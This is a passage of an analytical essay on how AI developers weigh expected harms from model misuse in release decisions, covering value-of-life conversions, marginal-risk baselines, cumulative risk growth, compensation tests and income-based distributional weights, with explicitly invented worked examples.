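Nearly every number below the $500 billion baseline is the team's own assumption, and they warn against using the figures in a release decision without independent checks. They didn't run the simulation in Murray's sixth step, so the $67.9 billion figure has no uncertainty range. The simulated attack suggests that organised groups with the model would succeed 60% of the time, but multiplying their chances of success at each stage gives 8.4%. With the lower figure, those groups would add about $2.5 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

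The estimate also leaves out AI's help to defenders, such as finding security holes so that companies can fix them. Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature against phishing and other low-skill crime, where most of the estimated harm lies. The total would fall to $43.1 billion if defensive AI prevented half of the added low-skill harm, and to $18.25 billion if it prevented all of it. The estimate is therefore probably too high in this respect, but even the lower of these totals is well above $1 billion.

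The comparison with California's law is loose because the $67.9 billion is a yearly total, mostly from small crimes, while the law's $1 billion applies to a single incident. Anterola and colleagues use the comparison only to give a sense of scale. A supporter of equal counting would reject the single-incident rule anyway.

The omission of deaths is more serious, at least for the view that every expected harm should count equally. Lukosiute and colleagues class deaths, lost quality of life and lost access to public services as indirect costs and exclude them because they are hard to estimate. The $500 billion therefore includes nothing for patients who die when a hospital loses its computers, and neither does the $67.9 billion, since Anterola and colleagues scale up from that baseline.

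For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues measure harm in casualties but give no estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that analysts have no record from which to estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success or the number of deaths. Experts can guess, but nobody can check their guesses against attacks that have never happened. A company that counted only the harms it could estimate would include phishing and leave out pandemics, roughly the reverse of what the labs' frameworks do.

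The harm from large cyberattacks is somewhat easier to estimate, because a few have happened. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* uses past cases and a small survey of experts and forecasters to estimate the damage from worms, programs that spread between computers on their own. If AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write the most powerful kind of exploit, worms that destroy data would plausibly add billions of dollars of damage a year.

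Companies also have a reason to produce low estimates, as Koessler and colleagues point out, and the many uncertain numbers involved give them room to do so. Lukosiute and colleagues believe that cybercrime data is too incomplete to directly show gradual increases due to AI, so a company that underestimated the harm by several billion dollars might never find out. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and having different people estimate different stages of an attack, so that nobody can easily push the total up or down.

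### Putting deaths and dollars on one scale

A company that wants one total for deaths and financial losses needs an exchange rate between them. Governments often use the value of a statistical life, which they base on how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying, not on the price at which anyone would agree to die. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed, and each would pay $142 to remove it. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million.

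The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million in analyses that use 2025 as their base year. The figure comes from its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for changes in prices and real incomes. The department started with $2.5 million in 1993, and its figure for 2012 was $9.1 million.

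At a rounded $14 million per life, the three invented misuses look like this:

| Misuse | Expected deaths per year | Value of the deaths | Other losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: attack that could kill 20,000 | 2 | $28 million | None counted | $28 million |
| B: fraud against 200,000 people | 0 | $0 | $400 million | $400 million |
| C: ransomware attacks on hospitals | 20 | $280 million | $100 million | $380 million |

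The total is $808 million a year. A, the only one of the three above the numerical severity floors, accounts for about 3% of it. With a limit of $1 billion a year, the developer could release the model. If A were ten times as likely, its expected harm would be $280 million a year and the total would exceed the limit, so equal counting can still block a release because of a catastrophe.

B comes out slightly worse than C, though it kills no one. The order reverses if a life is valued above $15 million. The department's figure has risen by half a million dollars in each of the last two years. At that rate it would pass $15 million for 2027, and the hospital attacks would then rank as worse even though the harm to their victims had not changed.

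Many people will object more to weighing money against lives than to the exact rate. At $14 million a life, 7,000 thefts of $2,000 are as bad as one death, and some philosophers deny that small losses to many people can add up to something as bad as a death. Koessler and colleagues call the value of a life a "thorny" judgement, but they argue that companies already make such judgements implicitly whenever they develop or release a model. Other people can at least dispute a rate that has been published.

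### Whether the count is neutral

Equal counting is appealing because it seems to take no side between victims. An analyst doesn't have to decide who deserves more concern, and a company can't quietly ignore people it has never heard of. The total also includes the many small losses that severity floors leave out, which often fall on people of modest means.

Counting each dollar of harm equally gives poorer victims less weight than richer ones. Suppose criminals steal a month's income from 1,000 people who earn $8,000 a month and from 10,000 people who earn $400 a month. The first group loses $8 million and the second loses $4 million. The second crime counts for half as much, even though it has ten times as many victims, and each loses the same share of their income and probably suffers more from it. A company that used total dollar losses to decide where to add safeguards would protect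 the richer group first.

The cybercrime baseline has the same bias. Lukosiute and colleagues scale up survey results from Britain and the United States to cover the world, and they would like data from more countries so that they could rely less on GDP. To the extent that they scale by GDP, a country with a tenth of another's GDP gets a tenth of the estimated harm, even if criminals attack as many people there.

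Values of life based on willingness to pay raise a similar problem, because people with less money can pay less to avoid a risk. The Department of Transportation uses one figure for its analyses, so a poor American's death counts as much as a rich one's. But it raises the figure as the country's real income grows, and by the same logic the figure would be lower in a poorer country. If it were proportional to income, the figure for a country with a tenth of America's income would be about $1.4 million, and 20 deaths in that country's hospitals would count as much as two in American hospitals.

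A company could avoid this by using $14 million everywhere. That would treat deaths equally, but the figure would no longer measure what people in most of the world are willing to pay. Using it would be a moral choice to count lives the same, and probably a good one. Financial losses would still count for more when they fell on the rich, unless the company also gave extra weight to poorer people's losses.

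The company could instead report deaths and dollars separately. Anterola and colleagues propose this for biology, where they measure harm in casualties partly to avoid "a contestable conversion parameter". For the three misuses, the company would report 22 expected deaths and $500 million of losses a year. It wouldn't need to put a price on a life, but it would have to set one limit for deaths and another for losses, and it couldn't say whether its next safeguard should protect the fraud victims or the hospital patients.

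## Counting only what a release adds, net of its benefits

The $67.9 billion estimate for cybercrime covered only the harm that AI would add to a world without it. But criminals already have AI models, and the estimate left out the new model's possible benefits. A developer can account for both by counting a victim only if this particular release made the harm more likely, and then asking whether the benefits outweigh the remaining harm. The largest developers all reason this way at some stage, though they use different baselines.

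### What the companies have written

OpenAI's "net new" test, one of its five criteria for tracking an ability, uses the tools of about 2021 as its baseline. OpenAI uses the same date in its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches that threshold if it gives someone with basic training meaningful help beyond what they would get from unlimited use of 2021 tools.

OpenAI takes rivals into account later, when its advisory group judges whether the safeguards are good enough. This judgment includes the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI may also lower the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company says it would first rigorously confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did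 not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. That last condition stops competition from pushing safeguards below the weakest company's, but almost any safeguards would meet it if that company has published a model's weights with none that work.

Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. GovAI points out that the promise always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy, it applied if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise with the risk-benefit determination it now publishes in its regular Risk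 Reports.

Anthropic describes a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems pose relatively less risk, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it relies partly on this argument while the risk from the whole industry is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of carrying on and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. It may also need approval from its board and trust. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small.

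Google's September 2025 framework was looser. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it allowed Google to justify a deployment on the grounds that it increased risk only slightly relative to competitors. The paper lowered Google's score for risk tolerance partly for this reason. Meta's 2025 framework set its highest threshold at models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, and assessed benefits alongside risks. Ziosi and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum on comparing risk with an earlier state of the world, and on companies' lack of a common baseline. They also warn that cost-benefit analysis works poorly where safety is critical, uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to measure.

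### Why a pause might save no one

Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, and one holds back because it can't make its model safe enough. Criminals use the other company's model instead and hurt the same people, so the pause protects no one. Anthropic argues that the outcome could be worse than if both had released, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

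Withholding a model can also cause deaths. OpenAI expects some of the greatest benefits of AI to come from the same abilities it tracks as dangerous, since a model that could help make a pathogen could also help find a cure, and one that can break into a network can help its owner repair it. If a model would prevent 30 deaths a year by helping hospitals fix their software, and criminals would use it to cause 20, then withholding it for a year would result in ten more deaths than releasing it. A company that looks only at expected harm from misuse leaves out the 30 people the model would save, whose lives matter as much as those of the 20 it would harm.

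This argument is strong, and anyone who rejects it has to explain why a company should accept more deaths overall in order to cause fewer itself. But the part about rivals applies only if a rival has a comparable model and will release it regardless, so a company that is ahead can't excuse a release by pointing to models that don't exist yet. When OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026, an analyst quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) thought it would be notable if one of the leading companies was the only one not pacing its work.

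Anthropic accepts this up to a point. If it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed those measures. However, "highly capable" here means past the threshold for automating AI research, so a clear lead in hacking or biology would not trigger either commitment. Anthropic (2026) has clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

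A pause might also do some good even if a rival went ahead. GovAI thinks it would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have pushed others to act on the collective problem. GovAI still preferred the new policy to a pause commitment with an escape clause. A company that wanted to use the clause would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The company has the same incentive under the new policy, but now has to make the argument in public.

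### How Anthropic weighed risks against benefits

Anthropic's second full Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, covered risks from misaligned models, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. As thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considered both the absolute risk and the marginal risk given other developers' models.

The estimate for novel biological weapons is the closest thing in the report to a count of victims. Anthropic divided the path to a catastrophe into three steps. It gave each well-resourced group a 1% to 10% chance of trying to design such a weapon, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use within a decade. Multiplying the highest figures gives 1 in 500 per group:

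0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.002

Anthropic's overall estimate ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. The high end is 0.2% a year, which fits about ten such groups. Anthropic noted that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, so a 0.2% chance would mean tens of billions. thezvi considers even the high estimate too low, partly because states have tried to build such weapons before and have let pathogens escape by accident.

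Anthropic listed the benefits of operating as a frontier AI company, including its delayed and restricted release of Mythos Preview, support for some safety laws, limits on the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, alignment research, robust safeguards, and publication of information about risks. It concluded that its continued AI development passes a cost-benefit test. thezvi saw some merit in several of the claims but remarked that Anthropic obviously could not be objective on the question.

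The risks and benefits have no common unit. Anthropic gave probabilities for the pandemic, but a list of good conduct can't be converted into lives saved, so outsiders can't check whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Some of the listed benefits also belong on the risk side of the comparison. Robust safeguards mostly reduce a risk Anthropic creates by building the models, and they benefit the world only if other companies copy them or would have served the same users less safely. The same report disclosed that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

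The weighing of risks against benefits can be very short. Anthropic's February report is more than ninety pages long, with about four pages on benefits and less than one on the overall risk assessment and risk-benefit determination.

METR, an outside group, also questioned the February report's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report and issued a second version of its review to cover the changes. The problem had grown by August, when Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an internal model, Model 2, because the company's most concrete tests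 no longer detected improvements in ability.

A more basic problem for victims of ordinary crime is that the comparison sets a minimum severity for harms but no minimum size for benefits. Anthropic considers catastrophic risks, and the August report left cyberattacks out of its core threats. The comparison can therefore count an hour a week saved by each of a million people but leave out the fraud victims in misuse B. To measure the net effect of a release, a company would have to apply the same minimum to both harms and benefits, or to neither.

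### The baseline decides who counts

The earlier figures for misuse C, ransomware attacks on hospitals, gave 20 deaths a year but did not show how many would happen without the model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that criminals would cause 11 of those deaths with the tools of 2021, 12 with the best models of 2023, and 18 with the models rivals sell today.

| Baseline | Deaths that would happen anyway | Deaths counted against the release |
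|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 11 | 9 |
| Best models of 2023 | 12 | 8 |
| Rivals' models today | 18 | 2 |

The model, criminals and hospitals are the same in every row, but the seven patients who count against the release under the first baseline are not counted under the last.

One company may use several baselines. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares a model with a world with only the best AI of 2023, while its marginal risk analysis compares the model with other companies' current systems. In its *Threat intelligence report* (2026), which covers real cases of misuse, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than without it. Each comparison may suit its purpose, but the choice of baseline can change whether a death is counted.

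A company that wants to know what its own decision will change should use today's world as its baseline and account for what rivals are likely to do next. A company that withheld its model would save 2 patients, not 9. But if two companies both reason this way and release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can truthfully claim that most of the deaths would have happened anyway, and those deaths count against neither. Koessler and colleagues worry that if companies account for the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. They also point out that it is unclear whether a company's baseline should include its own earlier models. If it does, a company could justify a dangerous release by pointing to one it had already made.

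A fixed baseline date avoids this problem but gets harder to use every year. Nobody can observe what criminals in 2026 would have done with the tools of 2021, and defenders have changed as well. A fixed date also counts against the newest release any harm that older models would still cause if the company withheld the new one. It is better suited to judging the industry as a whole than to deciding whether to release one model.

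Whichever baseline companies choose, they could at least measure what a release adds to it. In a typical study of biological or cyber risks, researchers compare what a model offers with what people can find through internet searches. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that comparing a model with other available models could be more informative about a single release. But according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations of open-weight models still don't systematically compare them with existing tools or closed models. Even if a good measurement shows that a model adds little harm on release day, the model may add more six months later, because people can retrain a downloaded copy and weaken its protections.

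### Ten small additions

A baseline that moves with the latest models also hides growth. Suppose each new release raises the yearly harm from misuse by 3%, and each developer compares its model with the world as the previous release left it. Every developer reports a 3% increase, which sounds tolerable. After ten releases, the harm has grown by 34%:

1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34

If the harm started at $500 billion a year, the estimate for cybercrime without AI, ten releases that each raised it by 3% would bring it to about $672 billion. The tenth release alone would add nearly $20 billion, compared with $15 billion for the first, but its developer would still report a 3% increase. Several companies that each publish a few models a year would soon reach ten releases.

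Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises without anyone noticing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as a baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, and it rejects the practice for successive open-weight releases.

Under a similar-looking principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as good overall as the existing state of the art. But a new train usually replaces an old one, so the total risk stays level or falls, whereas a new AI model adds to the models that criminals already have, and downloaded weights never leave circulation.

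The 3% increases do not have to accumulate, because models also help defenders. If better defence reduced harm by 3% after each release, total harm would barely change. But a developer that claims such an offset should measure it, and the defenders who improve may not be the ones under attack.

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed and limit the total increase. Under a 10% limit, three releases of this kind would be allowed, since together they add 9.3%, but a fourth would bring the total to 12.6%. The fourth company could fairly complain that its model was no worse than the others. Someone would have to divide the permitted increase among competitors, and a company can't do that in its own framework.

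### When the winners could pay but don't

Even if a release does more good than harm, the people who benefit may not be the people who are hurt. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed tests for changes with both winners and losers. A change passes Kaldor's test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. It passes Hicks's test if the losers could not gain by paying the winners enough to give it up. Neither test requires anyone to pay. If the winners did compensate the losers in full, some people would gain and nobody would end up worse off. Kaldor thought that whether the losers should be compensated was a political question, which economists could not settle as economists.

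Suppose a model saves a million users $1,000 each a year, and criminals use it for the hospital attacks in misuse C. Suppose also, for simplicity, that none of the harm from the attacks would have happened without the model. The users gain $1 billion, and the attacks do $380 million of harm if each death counts as $14 million. Each user could pay $380 towards compensation and still keep $620, so the release easily passes Kaldor's test. In practice the users keep the whole $1,000, the developer keeps the subscription revenue, and the patients and hospitals bear the $380 million of harm. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's makes compensating them a condition of release.

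Some risk standards allow a similar exchange. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation can accept a risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. A developer could use this principle to offset deaths in one hospital with lives saved in another, in which case total deaths would not rise but different people would die.

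Actual compensation would be difficult to arrange. A fund could repay a fraud victim's $2,000 but couldn't compensate a patient who has died. The developer could instead pay patients for the risk in advance. Each of the 400,000 patients in misuse C faces a 1 in 20,000 chance of death a year. At the same value of life, compensation for that risk would be $700 per patient, or $280 million in total, and the hospitals would need another $100 million. This leaves open whether the patients would also have to agree.

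Nobody can tell which victims the release added, either. If 18 of the 20 patients would have died without it, the other two can't be identified, because the attacks look much alike. A fund would have to pay all 20 families in full, divide compensation for two deaths among them, or leave each family to prove a link to the release that no court could trace.

Defenders of potential compensation have a plausible reply when each release harms different people. Over many releases, they can argue, someone who loses from one gains from the next, and if every release does more good than harm, most people should come out ahead without anyone arranging payments. But the same people may lose repeatedly, because criminals tend to return to whoever is easiest to rob. A clinic that can't afford a security team, for example, is exposed to every new model and may be among the last to use one for its own defence.

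## Giving more weight to people who cannot defend themselves

A clinic with no security team might count for more in a release decision for two reasons. The first is the fact that attacks on it succeed more often, which makes the expected harm higher even if everyone's losses count equally. The second is the moral claim that a loss matters more when it falls on someone who is already badly off. People who say that developers should protect the vulnerable often don't distinguish these reasons, but someone who rejects the moral claim still has to accept the factual one.

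### How weak defence raises expected harm

Suppose one wave of attacks hits 2,000 organisations, half of them well defended and half poorly defended. The figures are invented.

| Targets | Attacks | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well defended | 1,000 | 1% | $2 million | $20 million |
| Poorly defended | 1,000 | 10% | $0.5 million | $50 million |

Each poorly defended victim loses a quarter as much, but ten times as many attacks succeed, so the group loses two and a half times as much in total.

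An analyst who applied the average success rate, 5.5%, to both groups would estimate the harm at $110 million for the well-defended organisations and $27.5 million for the poorly defended group. That is nearly double the true total, and it attributes 80% of the harm to the group that bears 29% of it. An analyst who tested a model only against well-defended targets and assumed a 1% success rate everywhere would underestimate the total at $25 million, with only $5 million of it for the poorly defended group.

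Criminals also choose their targets. If they take roughly what their victims lose, an attack brings in $20,000 on average from a well-defended organisation and $50,000 from a poorly defended one. If they shifted 500 attacks from well-defended organisations to poorly defended ones, the total harm would rise from $70 million to $85 million, even with no change in anyone's defences.

The same reasoning applies to disease. Suppose a pathogen makes 10,000 people in each of two countries ill enough to need hospital care. In the country with enough beds, oxygen and staff, 2,000 of them die. In the other, 6,000 die. Someone who counts every death equally finds three times as much harm in the second country, without giving its people any extra weight.

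### Measuring defensive capacity

To use any of this, a developer has to know how well people can defend themselves. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose measuring it country by country, in three parts:

- Vulnerability covers background conditions such as poverty, population health and reliance on digital services.
- Coping capacity covers what a country can do in the immediate aftermath of an attack. For cyberattacks this includes the supply of security professionals and how widely people install software fixes. For chemical and biological attacks it includes emergency services, specialists and stockpiles of medicine.
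- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more security staff or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

They suggest that developers could use the results before a release. Where resilience to cyberattacks is low, a company might run different tests or set its model to refuse more requests. A model with some hacking ability might be a lower priority in a country that could cope with the attacks.

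Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia and found it hard to say whether the country was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. They could use a detailed international index for health security but found no comparable one for cybersecurity. Data is presumably even scarcer for many poorer countries, whose health systems also have fewer staff and beds to spare in an emergency.

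A national figure also hides differences within a country, which matter most here. One proposed stand-in for the supply of security professionals is a country's number of users on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. But programmers in the capital do little to protect a rural clinic that employs none of them. Small organisations often have no full-time security staff, and the person who installs updates may also run the payroll. Gandhi and colleagues say the framework could cover regions, cities or sectors instead of countries, which would help.

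*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines resilience as the capacity to keep repeating a cycle of identifying risks from AI, finding possible responses, and then carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. A small organisation can get a lot of help with the first two steps, since a government agency can publish a warning and a software company can write a fix, but someone still has to install the fix.

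### Priority to the worse off

The moral claim, unlike the arguments so far, requires caring more about some victims than about others. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two versions of it in a lecture about a choice described by Thomas Nagel. A parent has two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. The family can move to the suburbs, which would greatly benefit the healthy child, or to the city, where the disabled child would get treatment but benefit somewhat less than the healthy child would in the suburbs.

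A utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of benefits, picks the suburbs. An egalitarian may pick the city because it would make the children's lives more equal. Someone who gives priority to the worse off may also pick the city, but because they think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Philosophers now call this last view prioritarianism.

Parfit also imagined a world whose two halves don't know of each other. In one version, half the people have a well-being of 100 and the other half have 200. In the other version, everyone has 140. The unequal world has the higher average, 150, so a utilitarian prefers it. In a move to the equal world, each person in the better-off half would lose 60 and each person in the worse-off half would gain 40. A prioritarian prefers the equal world if each unit gained by the worse-off half counts more than one and a half times as much as each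 unit lost by the better-off half.

Egalitarians and prioritarians disagree about changes that hurt the better off and help nobody. Suppose an attack destroyed the backups of every rich hospital, leaving those hospitals as exposed as the poorest clinics. An egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that the attack made the world better in one respect. Parfit called this the levelling down objection. A prioritarian can deny that anything got better, because no clinic gained. This makes priority the more useful idea for a developer deciding whom to protect.

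Adler and Norheim, in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, express the extra weight for worse-off people mathematically. A utilitarian adds up everyone's well-being, while a prioritarian first transforms each person's well-being with a function that flattens out as well-being rises, such as the square root, and then adds up the results. If Andre has a well-being of 25 and Beatrice has 100, a loss of 9 takes Andre's score from 5 to 4 but Beatrice's only from 10 to about 9.5. Andre's loss therefore counts roughly twice as much as the same loss to Beatrice.

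Money matters more to people who have less of it, so a utilitarian already treats a theft from a poor person as worse. A prioritarian also gives extra weight to each unit of well-being that person loses.

Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, applies utilitarianism and prioritarianism to regulations that reduce the risk of death. The results differ from those of standard cost-benefit analysis, which favours richer people because it relies on willingness to pay. According to *Prioritarianism and Fatality Risk Regulation* (Hammitt and Treich, 2022), the value of reducing someone's risk of death depends far less on income under utilitarian and prioritarian methods, and can be higher for the poor if the worse off get enough priority. Prioritarians also favour the young over the old more than utilitarians do, since someone who dies young has had less of a life. That might lower the weight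 given to hospital attacks, where many of the victims are old.

A prioritarian also has to decide whether to judge how badly off people are by their prospects or by how their lives turn out. In misuse C, the invented ransomware attacks on hospitals, each of 400,000 patients faces a 1 in 20,000 chance of death, which barely lowers anyone's prospects. The patients therefore get extra weight under the first approach only if they were already badly off. Under the second, the 20 who die may get it even if they were doing well before, because some of them end up with short lives. Adler considers both but concentrates on outcomes.

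None of this gives extra weight to poor defence itself, which doesn't always go with low income. A wealthy dental practice may run old software, and a poor family may keep its savings in a bank with excellent security. There may still be a moral reason to give extra weight to people who *cannot* defend themselves, whatever their income. Most egalitarians, as Parfit describes them, don't object to inequalities that people bring about by choice. A patient doesn't choose the hospital's security, and a clinic with no money for security has little choice either. A profitable firm that skipped backups to save money has a weaker claim to extra weight.

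### Distributional weights

To put the moral claim into a cost estimate, an analyst can multiply each loss by a distributional weight:

weight = (median income ÷ victim's income)^1.3

The median is the middle household's income. The power, here 1.3, sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. With a power of zero, an extra dollar would again count the same at every income.

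Misuse B, the fraud that takes $2,000 from each of 200,000 people, costs $400 million. If the victims earn half the median income, the weight is 2^1.3, or about 2.46, and the weighted loss is $985 million. If they earn twice the median, the weight is about 0.41 and the weighted loss is $162 million.

Weighting harms by victims' income can change a release decision. Without weights, the three misuses cause $808 million in harm a year, below the limit of $1 billion. With weights, if the fraud victims earn half the median income, the total rises to about $1.39 billion and the release exceeds the limit. If they earn twice the median, the total falls to $570 million.

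Weights also correct the bias towards rich victims from counting dollars equally. In the earlier example, criminals stole a month's income from a richer group and from a larger, poorer one, and the poorer group's loss counted half as much as the richer group's. With a power of 1.3, it counts about 25 times as much. This figure is rough, because the formula works best for small changes in income, but it is probably closer to what the victims suffered.

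Businesses and hospitals are harder to weight because they have no household income. A hospital's $5 million loss may fall on its insurer, on taxpayers or on patients who wait longer for treatment. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, describes the same difficulty with regulations, where a company may first pay a cost and then pass it on to workers or customers.

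### Governments that have tried weights

The formula with a power of 1.3 comes from HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guidance on appraising public spending. Analysts first adjust household incomes for size, because a single person lives better on a given income than a family of four. If they apply weights, they must show the weighted and unweighted results side by side. The Treasury expects clear analysis of the effects on people's welfare where redistribution is a goal or the effects on different groups are highly significant, but it doesn't expect the full exercise for every proposal.

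The US Office of Management and Budget adopted a similar formula in November 2023, when it revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations. Agencies could weight a household's losses by the ratio of the median income to that household's income, raised to the power of 1.4. If the median household income were $75,000, a dollar lost by a household with an income of $25,000 would count as about $4.70, and a dollar lost by one with an income of $400,000 would count as about 10 cents.

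The revised circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024. In January 2025, the White House's presidential order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) required the budget office to bring back the 2003 version, and the office did so in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In April the office's director, Russell Vought, revoked a companion circular that used the same weights in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025). The 2003 version of Circular A-4 was still the current guidance when Cordes wrote in February 2026.

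Many economists had opposed the weights too, so politics was only part of the explanation. Cordes, who reviewed the draft for the budget office, objected that a weighted total mixes the question of whether a rule does more good than harm with the question of whether it distributes the benefits and harms fairly. He would show who gains and who loses, and leave the weighting to decision-makers and the political process. Equitable Growth (2025) disputes the practical criticism, arguing that weighting is feasible for many federal agencies.

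Cordes's proposal fits a government better than an AI company, because no political process follows if executives weigh the list of winners and losers privately. The British rule suits a developer better because it requires publishing both totals, so outsiders can see whether the weights changed the decision.

### Counting the same disadvantage twice

Weights can count a victim's disadvantage twice, most obviously with deaths. Pricing every death at $14 million already gives a poor victim more weight than a method based on what that person could pay. The 2023 circular therefore told agencies not to add income weights to a uniform value of life. By the same logic, a developer should not add weights to the $280 million for deaths in misuse C.

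An estimate of expected harm should include both how often attacks succeed, which weak defence increases, and how much each loss hurts the victim, which weights based on income reflect. In the wave of attacks above, the poorly defended group lost $50 million because attacks on it often succeeded. If the people who bore that loss earned half the median, the weighted figure would be $123 million, because each dollar lost also hurt them more. Critics could fairly object that a multiplier for poor defence itself counts the same weakness twice, unless the developer can give a separate reason for it, such as the victims' lack of choice.

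### Agreeing on a weight

HM Treasury uses different powers for essentially the same quantity. The 1.3 in the Green Book is an estimate of how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. The Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses 1.0 when it compares costs across time, and mentions estimates of up to 1.5.

| Power | Misuse B, victims on half the median | Misuse B, victims on twice the median |
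|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $800 million | $200 million |
| 1.3 | $985 million | $162 million |
| 1.4 | $1,056 million | $152 million |
| 1.5 | $1,131 million | $141 million |

This wide range may not affect the decision. The Treasury recommends finding the "switching value", the point at which an uncertain number would change the result. If the fraud victims earn half the median, the weighted harm from the three misuses exceeds $1 billion at any power above about 0.57, so someone who favours 1.0 and someone who favours 1.5 would both block the release.

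Choosing whose median to use is harder. An American on half the US median is still richer than most people in the world, and would get a weight below 1 if the developer used a global median. Changing the median multiplies every weight by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how victims compare with each other. But it can change whether the total exceeds a fixed limit, so the developer would have to choose the median and the limit together. The developer also usually won't know what the victims earn. It could try a few plausible incomes, as the Treasury suggests when a group's income is uncertain.

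### Incentives to stay undefended

If developers hold back models to protect people with weak defences, those people may have less reason to strengthen their defences. Insurers worry about the same thing, which is why they don't insure a house for more than it is worth.

The comparison is weak, though, because a distributional weight does not compensate the victim. A clinic that neglects its security still loses its files, and no single clinic could expect its own neglect to delay a release. The worry is more serious for large groups, such as an industry association or a government, which might put off an expensive upgrade if they expected developers to wait. A developer can reduce that risk by announcing in advance when a delay will end, and by basing weights on income rather than security so that a rich company gains no extra protection by neglecting its computers.

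### Helping people defend themselves instead

A developer could also leave the extra weight out of its release decision and spend money on defence. Suppose it costs $10,000 to help each of the 1,000 poorly defended organisations, and the help cuts the success rate of attacks from 10% to 2%. For $10 million, expected losses in one wave of attacks fall from $50 million to $10 million. The organisations would also be safer from attacks using rivals' models or downloaded model weights, which withholding one model would not prevent. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* argues that restrictions on models will work less well as training gets cheaper and more developers release powerful systems without safeguards.

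AI can do some of this work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI agents that find previously unknown security flaws, which lets defenders fix them early. It also says that AI could speed up research on medicines against biological and chemical attacks. OpenAI's guidelines include contributions to cyberdefence for models at its High cyber threshold and contributions to pandemic preparedness for models at its Critical biological threshold, but they don't specify who should get the help.

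That omission matters because helping only well-defended organisations can increase the harm to poorly defended ones. Suppose the well-defended organisations get the new tools first and halve their attackers' success rate to 0.5%. If criminals respond by moving 500 attacks to the poorly defended group, that group's losses rise from $50 million to $75 million, and total losses rise from $70 million to $80 million.

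Reaching small organisations takes more than a free tool. Fifty clinics that can't each hire a security specialist could share one, or a software supplier could install fixes for all its customers at once. Countries can also pool their efforts. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together.

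Helping people defend themselves takes time, and a public release gives criminals the model on the first day. Such help probably protects people better than withholding the model would if it reaches them before the release. For everyone else, the developer still has to decide how long to wait, or whether to give defenders access first, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and which defenders to include.

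## Limiting the risk imposed on each person

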